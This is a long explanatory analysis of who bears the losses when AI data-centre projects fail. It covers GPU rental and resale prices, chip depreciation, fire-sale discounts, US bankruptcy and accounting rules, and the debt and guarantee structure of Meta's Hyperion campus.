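| H100 | $6.62 | Late 2023, contract index |
| H100 | $2.83 | February 2026, same index |
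| H100 | $2.74 | Mid-October 2026, neocloud transactions |
| H100 | $3.53 | Mid-October 2026, median advertised price |
| B200 | $9.52 | 28 November 2026, implied price |
| B300 | $10.85 | 28 November 2026, implied price |

The contract index is from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as cited by IntuitionLabs. The other H100 figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the Blackwell figures come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The implied prices may differ from what customers pay.

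The H100's rent fell by 57% in a little over two years, during a boom. It then seems to have held fairly steady, although the February and October figures come from different measures. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents have risen this year while the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, has plunged. Customers are using more AI, but growth in their spending has slowed sharply. If investors stopped covering the gap between what AI developers spend and earn, chip rents would presumably fall too.

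The rental market showed signs of weakness by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suspect that some start-ups reserved too much. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut the rent on its Blackwell chips by 29%, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, as Anthropic handed chips back. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's account of rising rents a week later. EconoTimes found that H100, H200 and B200 rents all rose in the last full week of November, so there was no general collapse.

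Resale prices are harder to find. In a piece on pricing GPU loans, SemiAnalysis notes that rental deals are mostly private and that no active derivatives market offers a reference price for used chips. Barkr's quality-adjusted resale index rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026. Over roughly the same period, H100 rents fell 60% to 70% from their 2024 peak. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a buyer who expects less rent should pay more for a chip only if it will run for more hours or more years than previously expected. Part of the fall in rents may also have happened before the index began.

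Prices for the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, depend heavily on condition. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) lists the 40-gigabyte version at $10,000 to $12,000 new and about $7,800 refurbished, and cites a Reddit commenter who put used ones at $2,000 to $4,000. On these figures, a refurbished card keeps 65% to 78% of the new price, and a used card 17% to 40%. Laurent warns that such asking prices don't establish a market-wide discount.

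Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets* gives higher second-hand prices for the same card, at $8,000 to $12,000, or up to 80% of its original price. Hashrate Index finds that refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones. Someone selling thousands of chips in a hurry may not have time to test and certify them, so may have to accept the lower price.

### Do chips last three years or six?

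Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that technology companies were inflating their profits by assuming long lives for chips that Nvidia replaces with new models every two or three years. After two years, $2.8 billion of hardware has a book value of $1.87 billion if its cost is spread over six years, but $0.93 billion if it is spread over three.

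People disagree about whether the chips will still earn enough after three years to be worth running, though few doubt that they will still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* gives the main argument for a short life. Each new generation does more computing per watt, so an owner with a limited power supply may do better to replace old chips that still work. If an H100's electricity and cooling cost more than customers would pay for its output, the chip would be worth close to nothing, whatever its book value.

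An H100 chip rents for $2.74 an hour and uses about 11 cents of electricity in that time. This assumes that a server with eight chips draws its maximum of 8.5 kilowatts, cooling adds a quarter, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Repairs, staff and space add to the cost, but rents could fall a long way before switching the chip off saved money.

The argument for replacing older chips is stronger. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts and, at current rents, earns roughly $5.30 an hour per kilowatt, compared with $2.60 for an H100 server. An owner who can't get more power therefore has good reason to replace the older chips, provided the extra rent covers the price of the new ones.

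For now, there is plenty of work for both. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared finding a cluster to rent in 2026 to trying to buy drugs. IntuitionLabs noted that some H100 capacity had sold out even after rents fell. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's note suggests that older chips could run finished models, adapt them or handle ordinary business computing, if their price and power use are low enough. Customers still pay to use the H100 four years on, which is longer than the three-year estimate. The shortage has helped sustain that demand, and it is not yet clear whether the chip will last six years.

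The chips' lifetime matters less if the owner recovers the cost quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimated in January that an AI data centre could pay for itself in about a year at on-demand rents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. At the contract prices Cape Fear Advisors collected, an owner would recover this in 15 months at short-term rates, but in 2.7 to 5.2 years under five-year contracts, excluding running costs. If the chips lasted only three years, the best of those long contracts might recover the cost, but under the worst, the owner would rely on the customer to keep paying for obsolete equipment.

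If investment stopped abruptly, fewer new chips would arrive and half-empty buildings would have spare power, so owners would have less reason to retire old hardware. The old chips might stay in use for longer while earning much less.

### When the likely buyers are in trouble too

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) why fire sales happen, in which sound assets sell for much less than they are worth. A specialised asset is worth most to another company in the same industry. But whatever forced the owner to sell has often hurt its competitors as well, so they can't borrow to buy it. The asset then goes to an outsider, who offers less for fear of overpaying and because they may need to hire specialists to run it.

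Todd Pulvino tested this on used aircraft in *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998). Airlines with little capacity to borrow sold planes for about 14% less than the average market price. The discount appeared only when the industry was depressed. These airlines were also more likely to sell to outsiders, such as banks, especially in a downturn.

AI chips could sell at a larger discount than aircraft. An airline can park a plane until prices recover, but a chip would lose value in the meantime. Van Nieuwerburgh makes a similar comparison, noting that AI hardware has a shorter economic life and a greater risk of obsolescence. Pulvino's 14% discount is also measured against the market price, which has usually already fallen in a downturn, so the seller bears both the fall and the discount.

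Neoclouds, the usual buyers of old AI chips, are also badly placed. Hashrate Index describes a regular trade in which hyperscalers sell them ageing chips, but if credit dried up, many neoclouds would be trying to sell chips themselves. Hyperscalers have more cash and could buy chips cheaply, but after a fall in demand they might already have spare capacity. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives mentions a proposal for governments to buy the data centres of insolvent companies at a discount and use them for public AI models.

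Sellers would also have to compete with new chips. Nvidia's data-centre division sold $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, so the $2.8 billion of hardware at the example campus equals about three days of its sales. In a busy market, buyers could easily take that much. If orders stopped, Nvidia could have several weeks of unsold production, and if it cut the price of new chips, the price of used ones would fall too.

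### Selling the 200-megawatt campus

Suppose work on the 200-megawatt campus stops when the owner has paid for the building and power ($2.6 billion) and half the hardware has arrived ($2.8 billion). The assumed salvage rates are 60% for the building and power, and either 35% or 70% for the hardware.

| | Spent | Hardware at 35% | Hardware at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power, at 60% | $2.6 billion | $1.56 billion | $1.56 billion |
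| Hardware | $2.8 billion | $0.98 billion | $1.96 billion |
| Total | $5.4 billion | $2.54 billion | $3.52 billion |
| Share of spending recovered | | 47% | 65% |
| Stranded | | $2.86 billion | $1.88 billion |

Doubling the hardware's salvage value adds almost $1 billion to the amount recovered. Different lenders may have claims on the building and the chips, so the totals don't show how much each would get back.

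Recoveries of 35% and 70% of cost would be close to the book values of two-year-old chips depreciated over three and six years. These chips are nearly new, so a 35% recovery implies a severe fall in the market. If a forced sale lowers the price by 14%, as in Pulvino's study, the market price must already have fallen by 59%. H100 rents fell by about that much between late 2023 and February 2026, but over two years rather than a few months. A 70% recovery implies a fall of only 19%, which is smaller than SpaceX's recent 29% rent cut. If resale prices also fell by 29%, with the same forced-sale discount, the hardware would fetch 61% of its cost and the campus about $3.3 billion. This is only a rough check, because Barkr's index suggests that resale prices don't follow rents closely.

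The 60% for building and power is harder to test, because AI campuses have not been through a wave of forced sales. It matches the result for the finished building in the earlier example, where income fell by 44% and buyers wanted a 7% return. A site with scarce power near a large city might fetch more, while a remote one could fetch much less. If building and power fetched only 30% and hardware 35%, the campus would sell for $1.76 billion, about a third of what the owner had spent.

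## How are debt and equity written down when a project fails?

When a project fails, losses fall first on the owners, who are paid last, and then on the lenders, starting with the most junior. Settling the exact amounts may take a year or more, because contractors, tenants and a bankruptcy judge can all delay a sale. Accounting rules also let owners and lenders wait before they record a loss. A few data-centre projects failed in 2025 and 2026, but none has yet shown what lenders would recover from a large AI campus.

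### From the missed instalment to the sale

A construction lender pays out its loan in instalments. Each month the developer asks for money, an engineer checks the work, and the lender pays if the developer has met the loan's conditions. A common condition is that the unspent loan and the developer's own cash cover the remaining cost. If the cost rises or an investor withdraws, the developer has to make up the shortfall before the lender pays any more.

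By then the contractors may have done several weeks of unpaid work. They can usually stop work and file liens, which are claims on the property for unpaid bills. In many states a lien dates from the day work began on the site, so it may rank ahead of the lender's mortgage. Suppliers of transformers, chillers and chips will want cancellation fees for whatever they have started to make. They generally have no claim on the property, so they keep the project's deposits and are unsecured creditors for the rest of what they are owed.

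A lender that wants to sell the property free of these claims has to bring everyone who holds one into the case. The property news site Connect CRE describes a foreclosure suit filed on 17 July 2026 over a half-built residential tower in Boca Raton, Florida. The lenders, who include the insurer Athene, are suing over $417.7 million. Their suit names many contractors with liens and people who had agreed to buy flats, some of whom had already filed their own suits.

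A data centre can also lose its tenant if construction runs late. *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note by the litigation firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that Fluidstack can end its leases with TeraWulf if construction is more than 180 days late. Google's promise to support the rent would then never take effect. A late developer may also owe its tenant damages, unless a force majeure clause excuses delays caused by events outside the developer's control. Quinn Emanuel expects long arguments over whether labour shortages and slow utilities count as such events.

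The firm expects data-centre lenders to respond to a default much as lenders on office buildings do. They would demand repayment of the whole loan, take over the project's bank accounts, ask a court to appoint a receiver to run the property, and move towards foreclosure. In February 2024, a lender's trustee obtained a receiver for the Jericho Plaza offices after the owner defaulted on a $149 million mortgage.

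The lenders then have to decide whether to finish the project, wait or sell. The half-built data centre in the previous section wasn't worth the cost and risk of finishing after investment stopped. If it had needed only another $200 million, the lenders would almost certainly have finished it.

Delaying a sale makes more sense for the building than for the chips. At the lower of the previous section's two prices, the campus's $2.8 billion of hardware would sell for $980 million. If chip prices fell by another quarter within a year, the lenders would lose $245 million by waiting, and the price of the building and power would have to rise by 16% to offset that loss. The lenders could sell the chips immediately and keep the building, but the next owner would then have to install new chips before running the campus.

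A building without chips can sit idle for years. Work on Oceanwide Plaza, a group of unfinished towers in Los Angeles, stopped in 2019. Seven years later, Hilco Global's *Bankruptcy Plan Filed to Pave Way for Sale of Oceanwide Plaza* (2026) announced an agreement to sell it for $470 million.

### What a bankruptcy filing changes

A developer or neocloud that wants to stop a foreclosure can file for Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. The filing triggers an automatic stay, which bars creditors from seizing property or collecting debts without the court's permission. The court can lift the stay if the collateral is losing value and the borrower can't compensate the lender. It can also do so if the debts exceed the property's value and the company doesn't need the property to reorganise.

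A project company may get less time than a neocloud. A company that owns a single property and does little except collect rent generally has 90 days to propose a workable plan or start paying interest to the lender. A company that sells computing from its own chips could argue that this deadline doesn't apply because it runs a larger business.

The bankrupt company can also choose which contracts to keep. If it keeps one, it must make up any missed payments and continue to perform. If it rejects one, the rejection counts as a breach, and the other side gets a claim for damages that usually ranks with the unsecured debts. A bankrupt tenant normally has 120 days to decide whether to keep a lease on a building. The court can extend this by 90 days, and the tenant must pay rent in the meantime.

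If the data centre's owner goes bankrupt, a tenant whose lease has begun can also stay under these rules, even if the owner rejects the lease. If the lease hasn't begun, as is usual at half-built sites, the tenant can only claim damages. A buyer might therefore drop a tenant who had agreed a low rent and find another. It might insist that a tenant who had agreed a high rent keep to the deal, unless the building is already late enough for the tenant to leave.

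### How $2.4 billion of rent becomes a $360 million claim

Suppose a neocloud goes bankrupt and rejects a lease with 12 years left at $200 million a year, or $2.4 billion in all. The annual rent is about what the 200-megawatt site earned in the earlier examples.

Section 502(b)(6) of the Bankruptcy Code limits the landlord's claim for lost rent to the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease, up to a maximum of three years' rent. Fifteen per cent of 12 years is 1.8 years, so the landlord can claim $360 million, plus any rent already overdue. The one-year minimum applies to leases with less than six years and eight months to run, and the three-year maximum to those with more than 20 years.

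The landlord may not be paid its full claim. If unsecured creditors recover 30%, it gets $108 million, or 4.5% of the rent it expected. It can look for a new tenant, but if that tenant pays only $110 million a year, the shortfall over 12 years would be $1.08 billion, three times the landlord's maximum claim.

Courts disagree about whether the 15% applies to the remaining lease term or the remaining rent, and the two methods give different amounts if the rent rises. With increases of 3% a year, 15% of the remaining rent is $426 million, while the rent for the next 1.8 years, which is 15% of the remaining term, is $365 million.

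The limit generally doesn't protect a solvent parent company that guaranteed the lease, so the landlord can still pursue the parent for the full loss. The limit also covers only leases of land and buildings. An AI developer that rejects a contract to buy computing could face a claim for the supplier's whole loss, less whatever the supplier could earn by selling the capacity to someone else. A neocloud's landlord may therefore have a much smaller claim against the neocloud than the neocloud has against its own failed customer, even though both contracts concern the same site.

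### Chip lenders have no equivalent of the aircraft rule

Aircraft lenders get better treatment. Under section 1110 of the Bankruptcy Code, an airline has 60 days after filing to agree to keep up its payments and to catch up on those it missed. If it doesn't, the lender can take the plane back despite the stay.

Congress has given chip lenders no such right, although chips lose value faster than planes. Over a six-month stay, the $2.8 billion of hardware would lose $233 million of book value if depreciated over six years, or $467 million if depreciated over three. A lender can ask the court for payments to cover the fall in its collateral's value. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a lender whose collateral is worth less than its debt gets no interest for the delay.

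Leasing comes closest to the aircraft rule. If a separate project company owns the chips and leases them to the operator, an operator that files for bankruptcy must normally pay the rent that falls due from 60 days after filing until it decides whether to keep the lease. If it rejects the lease, the chips go back to the project company and its lenders. These rules apply only if the court accepts that the lease is not a disguised loan.

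The Bitcoin-mining company NFN8 filed for Chapter 11 in February 2026. It had sold several thousand mining machines to investors and leased them back, in deals with more than 250 counterparties, according to ElevenFlo, a bankruptcy research site. An investor owns the machine if a court treats such a deal as a lease. If the court treats it as a loan, an investor who never registered a claim on the machine may rank as an unsecured lender. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Miner NFN8 Files Chapter 11 After Fire, Lease Strain* (2026) reports that NFN8 borrowed $2.75 million to keep operating while it tried to sell everything. Lenders at this stage can often get the court to rank their loans ahead of older debts.

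### Dividing the proceeds

In a section 363 sale, which a US bankruptcy court supervises, the buyer can take the property free of the old debts, and the creditors' claims move to the sale proceeds. For the campus on which the owner had spent $5.4 billion, senior lenders supplied $3.0 billion, junior lenders $1.05 billion and the owners $1.35 billion. Liens and sale costs of $0.2 billion are assumed to rank first, and the sale prices are the three from the previous section.

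| | Worst price | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $1.76 billion | $2.54 billion | $3.52 billion |
| Left after liens and costs | $1.56 billion | $2.34 billion | $3.32 billion |
| Senior lenders receive | $1.56 billion (52%) | $2.34 billion (78%) | $3.0 billion (100%) |
| Junior lenders receive | Nothing | Nothing | $0.32 billion (30%) |
| Owners receive | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

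The junior lenders get nothing unless the campus sells for more than $3.2 billion, and the owners get nothing unless it sells for more than $4.25 billion, which is 79% of what it cost.

Delay hurts the junior lenders most when the sale would leave something for them. Senior lenders can claim interest during a bankruptcy if their collateral is worth more than their debt, as it is at the high price. At 8%, a year's interest on $3.0 billion of senior debt is $240 million. If the sale takes a year longer and the price stays the same, the junior lenders' recovery falls from $320 million to $80 million, or from 30% to 8% of what they are owed. At the low price they would get nothing from a quick sale, so they lose nothing by opposing it and hoping that the market improves.

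These recoveries also depend on debt having paid for 75% of the project. In a November paper, Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su found substantial equity cushions behind the industry's existing obligations (reported in Nordqvist, 2026, *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread across*). They also modelled an expansion in which debt pays for nearly 60% of the cost, which makes the cushions thinner. With 60% debt, the campus's lenders as a group would recover 72% at the low price, instead of 58%, and everything at the high price.

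A loan can look safer when the lender measures it against the property's appraised value instead of its cost. ArentFox Schiff puts borrowing through data-centre asset-backed securities at roughly 65–70% of value, and already considers the remaining 30–35% a thin cushion. The finished building in the previous section cost $2.6 billion but was worth $4.43 billion in a good market. A loan of 70% of that value would be $3.1 billion, so the owner could take out everything it had put in plus another $0.5 billion. If the value then fell to $1.56 billion, as in the example, the lenders would recover only about half of their money, before costs.

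### Taking the campus instead of the cash

Instead of accepting a low offer, a secured lender can make a credit bid, which means it offers to cancel debt it is owed rather than pay cash. Bondoro's *F-Star Socorro* describes a sale of four Texas properties, none of them a data centre, in which the lender bid $90 million of its debt and agreed to pay whatever cash was needed to clear claims that ranked ahead of its own. The senior lenders on the campus could do the same with their $3.0 billion, paying perhaps $0.2 billion in cash for the liens and costs. Their debt would count as repaid in full, but they would know how much they had actually recovered only when they sold or rented out the campus.

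Alternatively, the company can keep the assets and give its lenders shares in place of some of their debt. Each class of creditors votes on the plan, and a class accepts if its supporters hold at least two thirds of the debt voted and are more than half of the voters. If a class refuses, the court can generally still approve the plan, but nobody who ranks below that class may keep anything until the class has received full value.

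The dispute is then mostly about what the company is worth. If the judge decides that the campus is worth $2.34 billion after costs, the senior lenders can take all of the shares. If the judge values it at $3.32 billion, the junior lenders are entitled to $320 million. The junior lenders therefore hire experts who put a higher value on the campus than the senior lenders' experts do. If the senior lenders win and the price later recovers, they gain as owners of the shares.

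The computers may keep running after a project fails. An expert quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expects a struggling neocloud's assets to be sold or change control, "and they'll probably be repriced". The new owner can then charge less, which is good for the neocloud's customers but less good for competitors that still have to pay off the full cost of their chips.

Creditors may also challenge the order of payment. According to Quinn Emanuel, they can ask the court to reverse a transfer of assets to a project company, to combine the project company's debts and assets with its parent's, or to move a lender down the order for behaving unfairly. Courts rarely combine separate companies, but even a weak challenge can delay payments for months. Many loans also contain cross-default clauses, under which a default at one project puts the borrower's other loans in default,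 so a dispute about one campus can spread to several more.

### When the owner records the loss

Owners can record an impairment before they sell an asset, but US accounting rules often let them wait until the sale. A company has to test an asset when something suggests trouble, such as a lost tenant or a halt in construction. It adds up all the cash it expects the asset to bring in, without discounting later payments. It records a loss only if the total is less than the asset's book value, in which case it writes the asset down to its fair value, which is roughly what a buyer would pay.

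International rules have no undiscounted test. The company compares the book value with either the sale price after selling costs or the discounted value of future cash flows, whichever is higher. In the table, the campus has a book value of $5.4 billion and would sell for $3.9 billion, ignoring selling costs.

| Cash the owner expects | Loss under US rules | Loss under international rules |
|---|---|---|
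| $5.6 billion | None | $1.5 billion |
| $5.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The sale price can be so far below the expected cash because the cash arrives slowly. If the $5.6 billion came in as $700 million a year for eight years, a buyer who wanted a 9% return would pay up to about $3.9 billion for it today.

Under the US rules, cutting the forecast by 7%, from $5.6 billion to $5.2 billion, means the owner records a loss of $1.5 billion instead of none. The owner makes that forecast, and nobody can prove what a data centre will earn in its eighth year. An auditor can object to an implausible forecast, but the higher figure is almost as plausible as the lower one.

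The accounts can also show positive equity when the owners' stake is worthless. The campus has $4.05 billion of debt and a book value of $5.4 billion, which leaves the owners $1.35 billion of equity on paper. But at a sale price of $3.9 billion, the campus is worth less than its debt.

Large companies may also record losses late because they test assets for impairment in groups. Each group is the smallest set of assets whose cash flows are largely independent of the rest. A data centre with its own tenant may be a group by itself, but a hyperscaler that moves work among many sites may be able to test them together, so the profits of busy sites can hide the loss on an empty one.

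The recorded value of a construction site can be harder to defend, because the forecast has to subtract the money still needed to finish the project. The undiscounted test no longer applies once the company has committed to a sale and the asset meets the conditions for being "held for sale". The company must then value the asset at no more than the expected price less selling costs. An owner still hoping for a recovery therefore has an accounting reason not to put the campus on the market. If the recovery comes, international rules allow the owner to reverse an earlier write-down of an asset it has kept, but US rules don't.

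### When the lenders record theirs

The same loan can have different values in different lenders' accounts. These are the usual US treatments:

| Lender | Value in the accounts | What brings out the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank that keeps the loan | Amount owed, less an allowance for expected losses | A worse forecast, or a likely foreclosure |
| Private credit fund | Estimated market value, usually each quarter | A lower valuation by the manager |
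| Life insurer | Cost, except for the lowest-graded bonds | A default or a severe downgrade |
| Mutual fund holding a traded bond | Market price | The next trade |

A bank must set aside an allowance for expected losses as soon as it makes a loan, but it bases the amount on its own forecast. Suppose it holds $100 million of the campus's senior debt and has set aside 2%. Once foreclosure is probable, it must instead base the allowance on the value of the collateral. At the low sale price, the allowance would rise from $2 million to $22 million.

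A borrower may not miss a payment until long after a project is in trouble. Construction loans often include a reserve to cover interest until the building opens. A $3.0 billion loan at 8% incurs $20 million of interest a month, so a $180 million reserve lasts nine months. If work stopped in January and the lenders let the borrower keep drawing on the reserve, the first missed payment would come in October. Banks normally stop counting interest as income when a payment is 90 days late, which would be the following January. The loan could therefore appear sound for a year after work stopped, unless the bank had already lowered its forecast for the loan.

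Many data-centre loans are not yet backed by rental income. Quinn Emanuel cites project-finance lawyers who have seen lenders count revenue that tenants have agreed to pay but have not started paying. Until tenants start paying rent, the borrower can't miss a rent-funded payment.

Private credit funds should in principle write down loans faster, since they estimate their market value every quarter. But the loans seldom trade, so the manager values them with a model, often with help from an outside valuer, and two funds can report different values for the same loan. The lender may also agree to add unpaid interest to the debt, which lets the fund keep reporting income without receiving cash. Quinn Emanuel notes that private lenders and borrowers usually settle disputes by negotiation or confidential arbitration, so outsiders may not hear of a problem until it has grown.

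Life insurers can be slower still to record losses. US regulators sort their bonds into six grades, and an insurer generally carries a bond in the top five at cost, adjusted over time for any premium or discount. It has to write the bond down if it no longer expects to get its money back. A downgrade can affect the insurer before then, because it needs more capital to support the bond even if the bond's reported value stays the same.

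Selling a loan gives holders of similar loans a price to compare with. *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that an unnamed seller put about a dozen data-centre loans, worth $500 million, up for auction in early November 2026. One of them was tied to a site in OpenAI's Stargate programme where Oracle had issued a force majeure notice. If loans like these sold for 85 cents on the dollar, a fund that valued similar ones at 98 cents would have to justify the difference. A high price would suggest that the caution about data-centre debt had gone too far. A seller may also have reasons unrelated to the loans' quality, such as holding too much debt from one industry.

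### The failures so far

The closest case to a failed AI campus is RELLIS Campus Data and Research Center, a small developer based in Bryan, Texas, which filed for Chapter 11 on 5 November 2025. Bondoro's *Filing Alert* lists its assets and its liabilities at between $10 million and $50 million each. The company expected to have money left for unsecured creditors. If so, its secured lenders would be repaid in full or nearly so.

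Six months later, the company behind a Texas A&M-affiliated data centre, evidently the same one, asked the court for permission to hire an investment banker to look for alternatives to a long-planned sale (Lever, 2026, *Texas A&M Data Center Seeks New Buyer For Ch. 11 Sale*). The project survived, and in July 2026 Bryan's city council approved a replacement tax break for it (Graves, 2026, *Back on track*).

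In October, *New Reveille AI Compute Center coming to Texas A&M RELLIS Campus* (Graves, 2026) described plans for an AI centre on the same campus that would create 250 to 300 trade jobs. It is unclear whether this is the bankrupt company's project under a new name, or how much the creditors have received. The site at least still attracted interest in a strong market.

Compass Datacenters, which the investment firm Brookfield backs, abandoned a much larger project at an earlier stage. It had planned a campus of more than 800 acres in Prince William County, Virginia, but courts cancelled the zoning approvals. Bloomberg Law's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) traces the rulings to a dispute about newspaper advertising. A developer at this stage has usually spent mostly the owners' money on land options, lawyers and design, so the loss probably fell on equity.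 Blackstone's data-centre company, QTS, had planned a campus of similar size next door and in May was still fighting in court to save it.

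## Who loses if Meta leaves the Hyperion data centre?

If Meta leaves its Hyperion campus in Louisiana and keeps its promises, Meta bears most of the loss and the lenders should get their money back. The lenders lose if Meta can't pay, if its guarantee doesn't cover the full debt, or possibly if Meta abandons the campus before it opens. Meta can't make a normal exit before 2033, so the lenders depend on its finances many years from now.

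### Who put in the money

Meta started building Hyperion alone. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture in which funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% and Meta owns 20% (Meta, 2025). The two sides agreed to fund about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their stakes. This money covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips. The campus is 2,064 megawatts, so the cost is about $13 million per megawatt, the same as for the building and power connection in the 200-megawatt example.

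The venture is usually called Beignet, after the project company that borrowed the money. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* puts the debt at $27.3 billion. That is about 90% of the project's $30 billion of assets, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. The assets probably exceed the development costs because some of the borrowed money must cover interest of about $1.8 billion a year until the rent starts.

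S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. According to The Information, S&P's analysts thought the project itself was fairly risky but that Meta's backing reduced the risk. Investors received a yield of 6.58%, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates is at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds. The difference comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, and Meta pays it through the rent.

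### What Meta has promised

Meta will be the only tenant. Its leases start in 2029 and last four years. It can renew them for up to 20 years in total, but it hasn't committed to any rent after the first four. In its first-quarter report, Meta (2026) values the initial leases at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year.

A lender would not normally accept four years of rent as security for a loan that lasts until 2049, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the difference between the property's fair value at the time and an agreed minimum. The minimum starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and declines over time. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, until about 2045.

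Meta's 2026 filing puts the maximum payment at the entire gap between the campus's fair value and the agreed minimum. Its 2025 announcement called this a "capped cash payment", but the cap seems to be the agreed minimum itself, rather than a lower limit that would leave Meta paying only part of a large shortfall. Meta would owe the full minimum only if the campus were worth nothing.

The lenders need the guaranteed minimum to fall no faster than the debt. Meta hasn't published the schedule for the minimum. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an anonymous compilation, cites the JPMorgan strategist Michael Cembalest as finding that the minimum always stays above the remaining debt. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the starting figures of $28 billion for the minimum and $27.3 billion for the debt.

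The table shows how much debt would remain at each exit date if Beignet repaid it in equal annual instalments from 2029. The real repayment schedule may differ.

| Meta can leave in | Debt remaining (example) | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $24.2 billion | In force |
| 2037 | $20.3 billion | In force |
| 2041 | $15.1 billion | In force |
| 2045 | $8.5 billion | Ends at about this time |
| 2049 | Nothing | Ended |

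The guarantee presumably covers an exit in 2045, just as the 16 years run out, because lenders would otherwise have $8.5 billion at risk. If Meta renews in 2045, its last lease runs until the debt is due.

### What the lenders would get back

Suppose the campus sells for a price *P*. The guaranteed minimum is *G*, the most Meta can be made to pay is *C*, and the remaining debt is *D*. Then:

Meta's payment = the smaller of *C* and max(0, *G* − *P*)

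Lenders' loss = max(0, *D* − *P* − Meta's payment)

The next table assumes that Meta leaves when the debt and the guaranteed minimum are both $25 billion, close to the 2033 figure above, and that the campus sells for $10 billion. It also assumes that the lenders are repaid in full before the owners get anything.

| | Meta pays | Lenders receive | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta pays in full | $15 billion | $25 billion | Nothing |
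| A cap limits Meta's payment to $12 billion | $12 billion | $22 billion | $3 billion |
| Meta can't pay anything | Nothing | $10 billion | $15 billion |

The $12 billion cap is hypothetical, but a guarantee that shrank faster than the debt could cause the same loss. If the guaranteed minimum had fallen to $22 billion while the debt was still $25 billion, Meta would again pay $12 billion and the lenders would lose $3 billion.

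The worst case may understate what lenders would recover from a bankrupt Meta, because they would still have a $15 billion claim against it. If Meta's unsecured creditors got back 40%, the lenders would receive another $6 billion and their loss would fall to $9 billion.

The owners' stakes would be worthless in all of these cases, though the owners might already have received some income from the rent. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Blue Owl's funds paid about $2.5 billion for their stake, and Meta valued its own at $2.37 billion in March 2026.

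A price of $10 billion is 37% of the development cost, between the 30% and 60% assumed earlier for a building and its power connection. At 60%, the campus would sell for $16.2 billion and Meta would pay $8.8 billion. A low price is plausible because the buyer would probably have to supply the chips. Equipping the campus would cost about $58 billion at the hardware prices in the 200-megawatt example, and few companies could afford that even in a good market.

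The campus's sale price could also differ from its fair value. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a guarantee based on an actual sale, while Meta's filing refers to fair value. If an appraiser valued the campus at $14 billion but it sold for $10 billion, a payment based on the appraisal would be $11 billion. The lenders would then be $4 billion short, even though Meta had paid everything it owed.

### Would Meta want to leave?

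The guarantee makes it expensive for Meta to leave when the campus is hard to sell. In the example, Meta would have to pay $15 billion in 2033 if it left, and it could no longer use the campus. If it renewed at the same rent, it would pay $12.3 billion over four years and could keep using the campus.

Renewing could also reduce the cost of leaving later. Suppose the guaranteed minimum fell from $25 billion to $21 billion by 2037, roughly in line with the debt, while the sale price stayed at $10 billion. Meta would then owe $11 billion if it left, instead of $15 billion. That $4 billion saving would reduce the net cost of renting for four more years to $8.3 billion, or about $2.1 billion a year. If the sale price also fell by $4 billion, Meta would save nothing.

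Meta might therefore keep a campus that it would not rent at full price. But if it had no use for the computing, leaving in 2033 would be cheaper than staying.

### How thin is the $1.12 cushion?

Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, citing Van Nieuwerburgh's work, reports that Hyperion will have only $1.12 of cash for every $1 of debt payment. Lenders call this the debt-service coverage ratio:

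Coverage ratio = cash available for debt payments ÷ interest and principal due

If Beignet repaid its debt in equal instalments, it would owe about $2.5 billion a year, so a ratio of 1.12 implies about $2.8 billion of available cash a year. Rent under Meta's first leases averages $3.1 billion a year, which fits this estimate if some of the rent covers other costs or goes to the owners.

The available cash could fall by only 11% before it no longer covered the payments, a margin Schmedders calls "wafer-thin". It would be for a building that relied on many small tenants, but Hyperion's income is rent that Meta has agreed to pay, so it shouldn't vary much during a lease. If Meta leaves, the rent stops altogether, and even a coverage ratio of 1.5 wouldn't help for long.

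The ratio matters more if Meta gives up only part of the campus, which Van Nieuwerburgh says it can do at each renewal. If Meta left buildings that supplied a fifth of the cash, the remaining cash would cover only 90% of the original debt payments. The money from selling those buildings and Meta's payment under the guarantee would have to repay enough debt for the remaining cash to cover the payments on the rest.

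### If construction stops before 2029

The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, so on the published terms it doesn't protect lenders during Hyperion's construction. Rent payments haven't started either. If lenders stopped financing new projects, the work wouldn't necessarily stop, because Beignet has already raised its debt. The bigger danger is that Meta might decide it no longer wants the campus.

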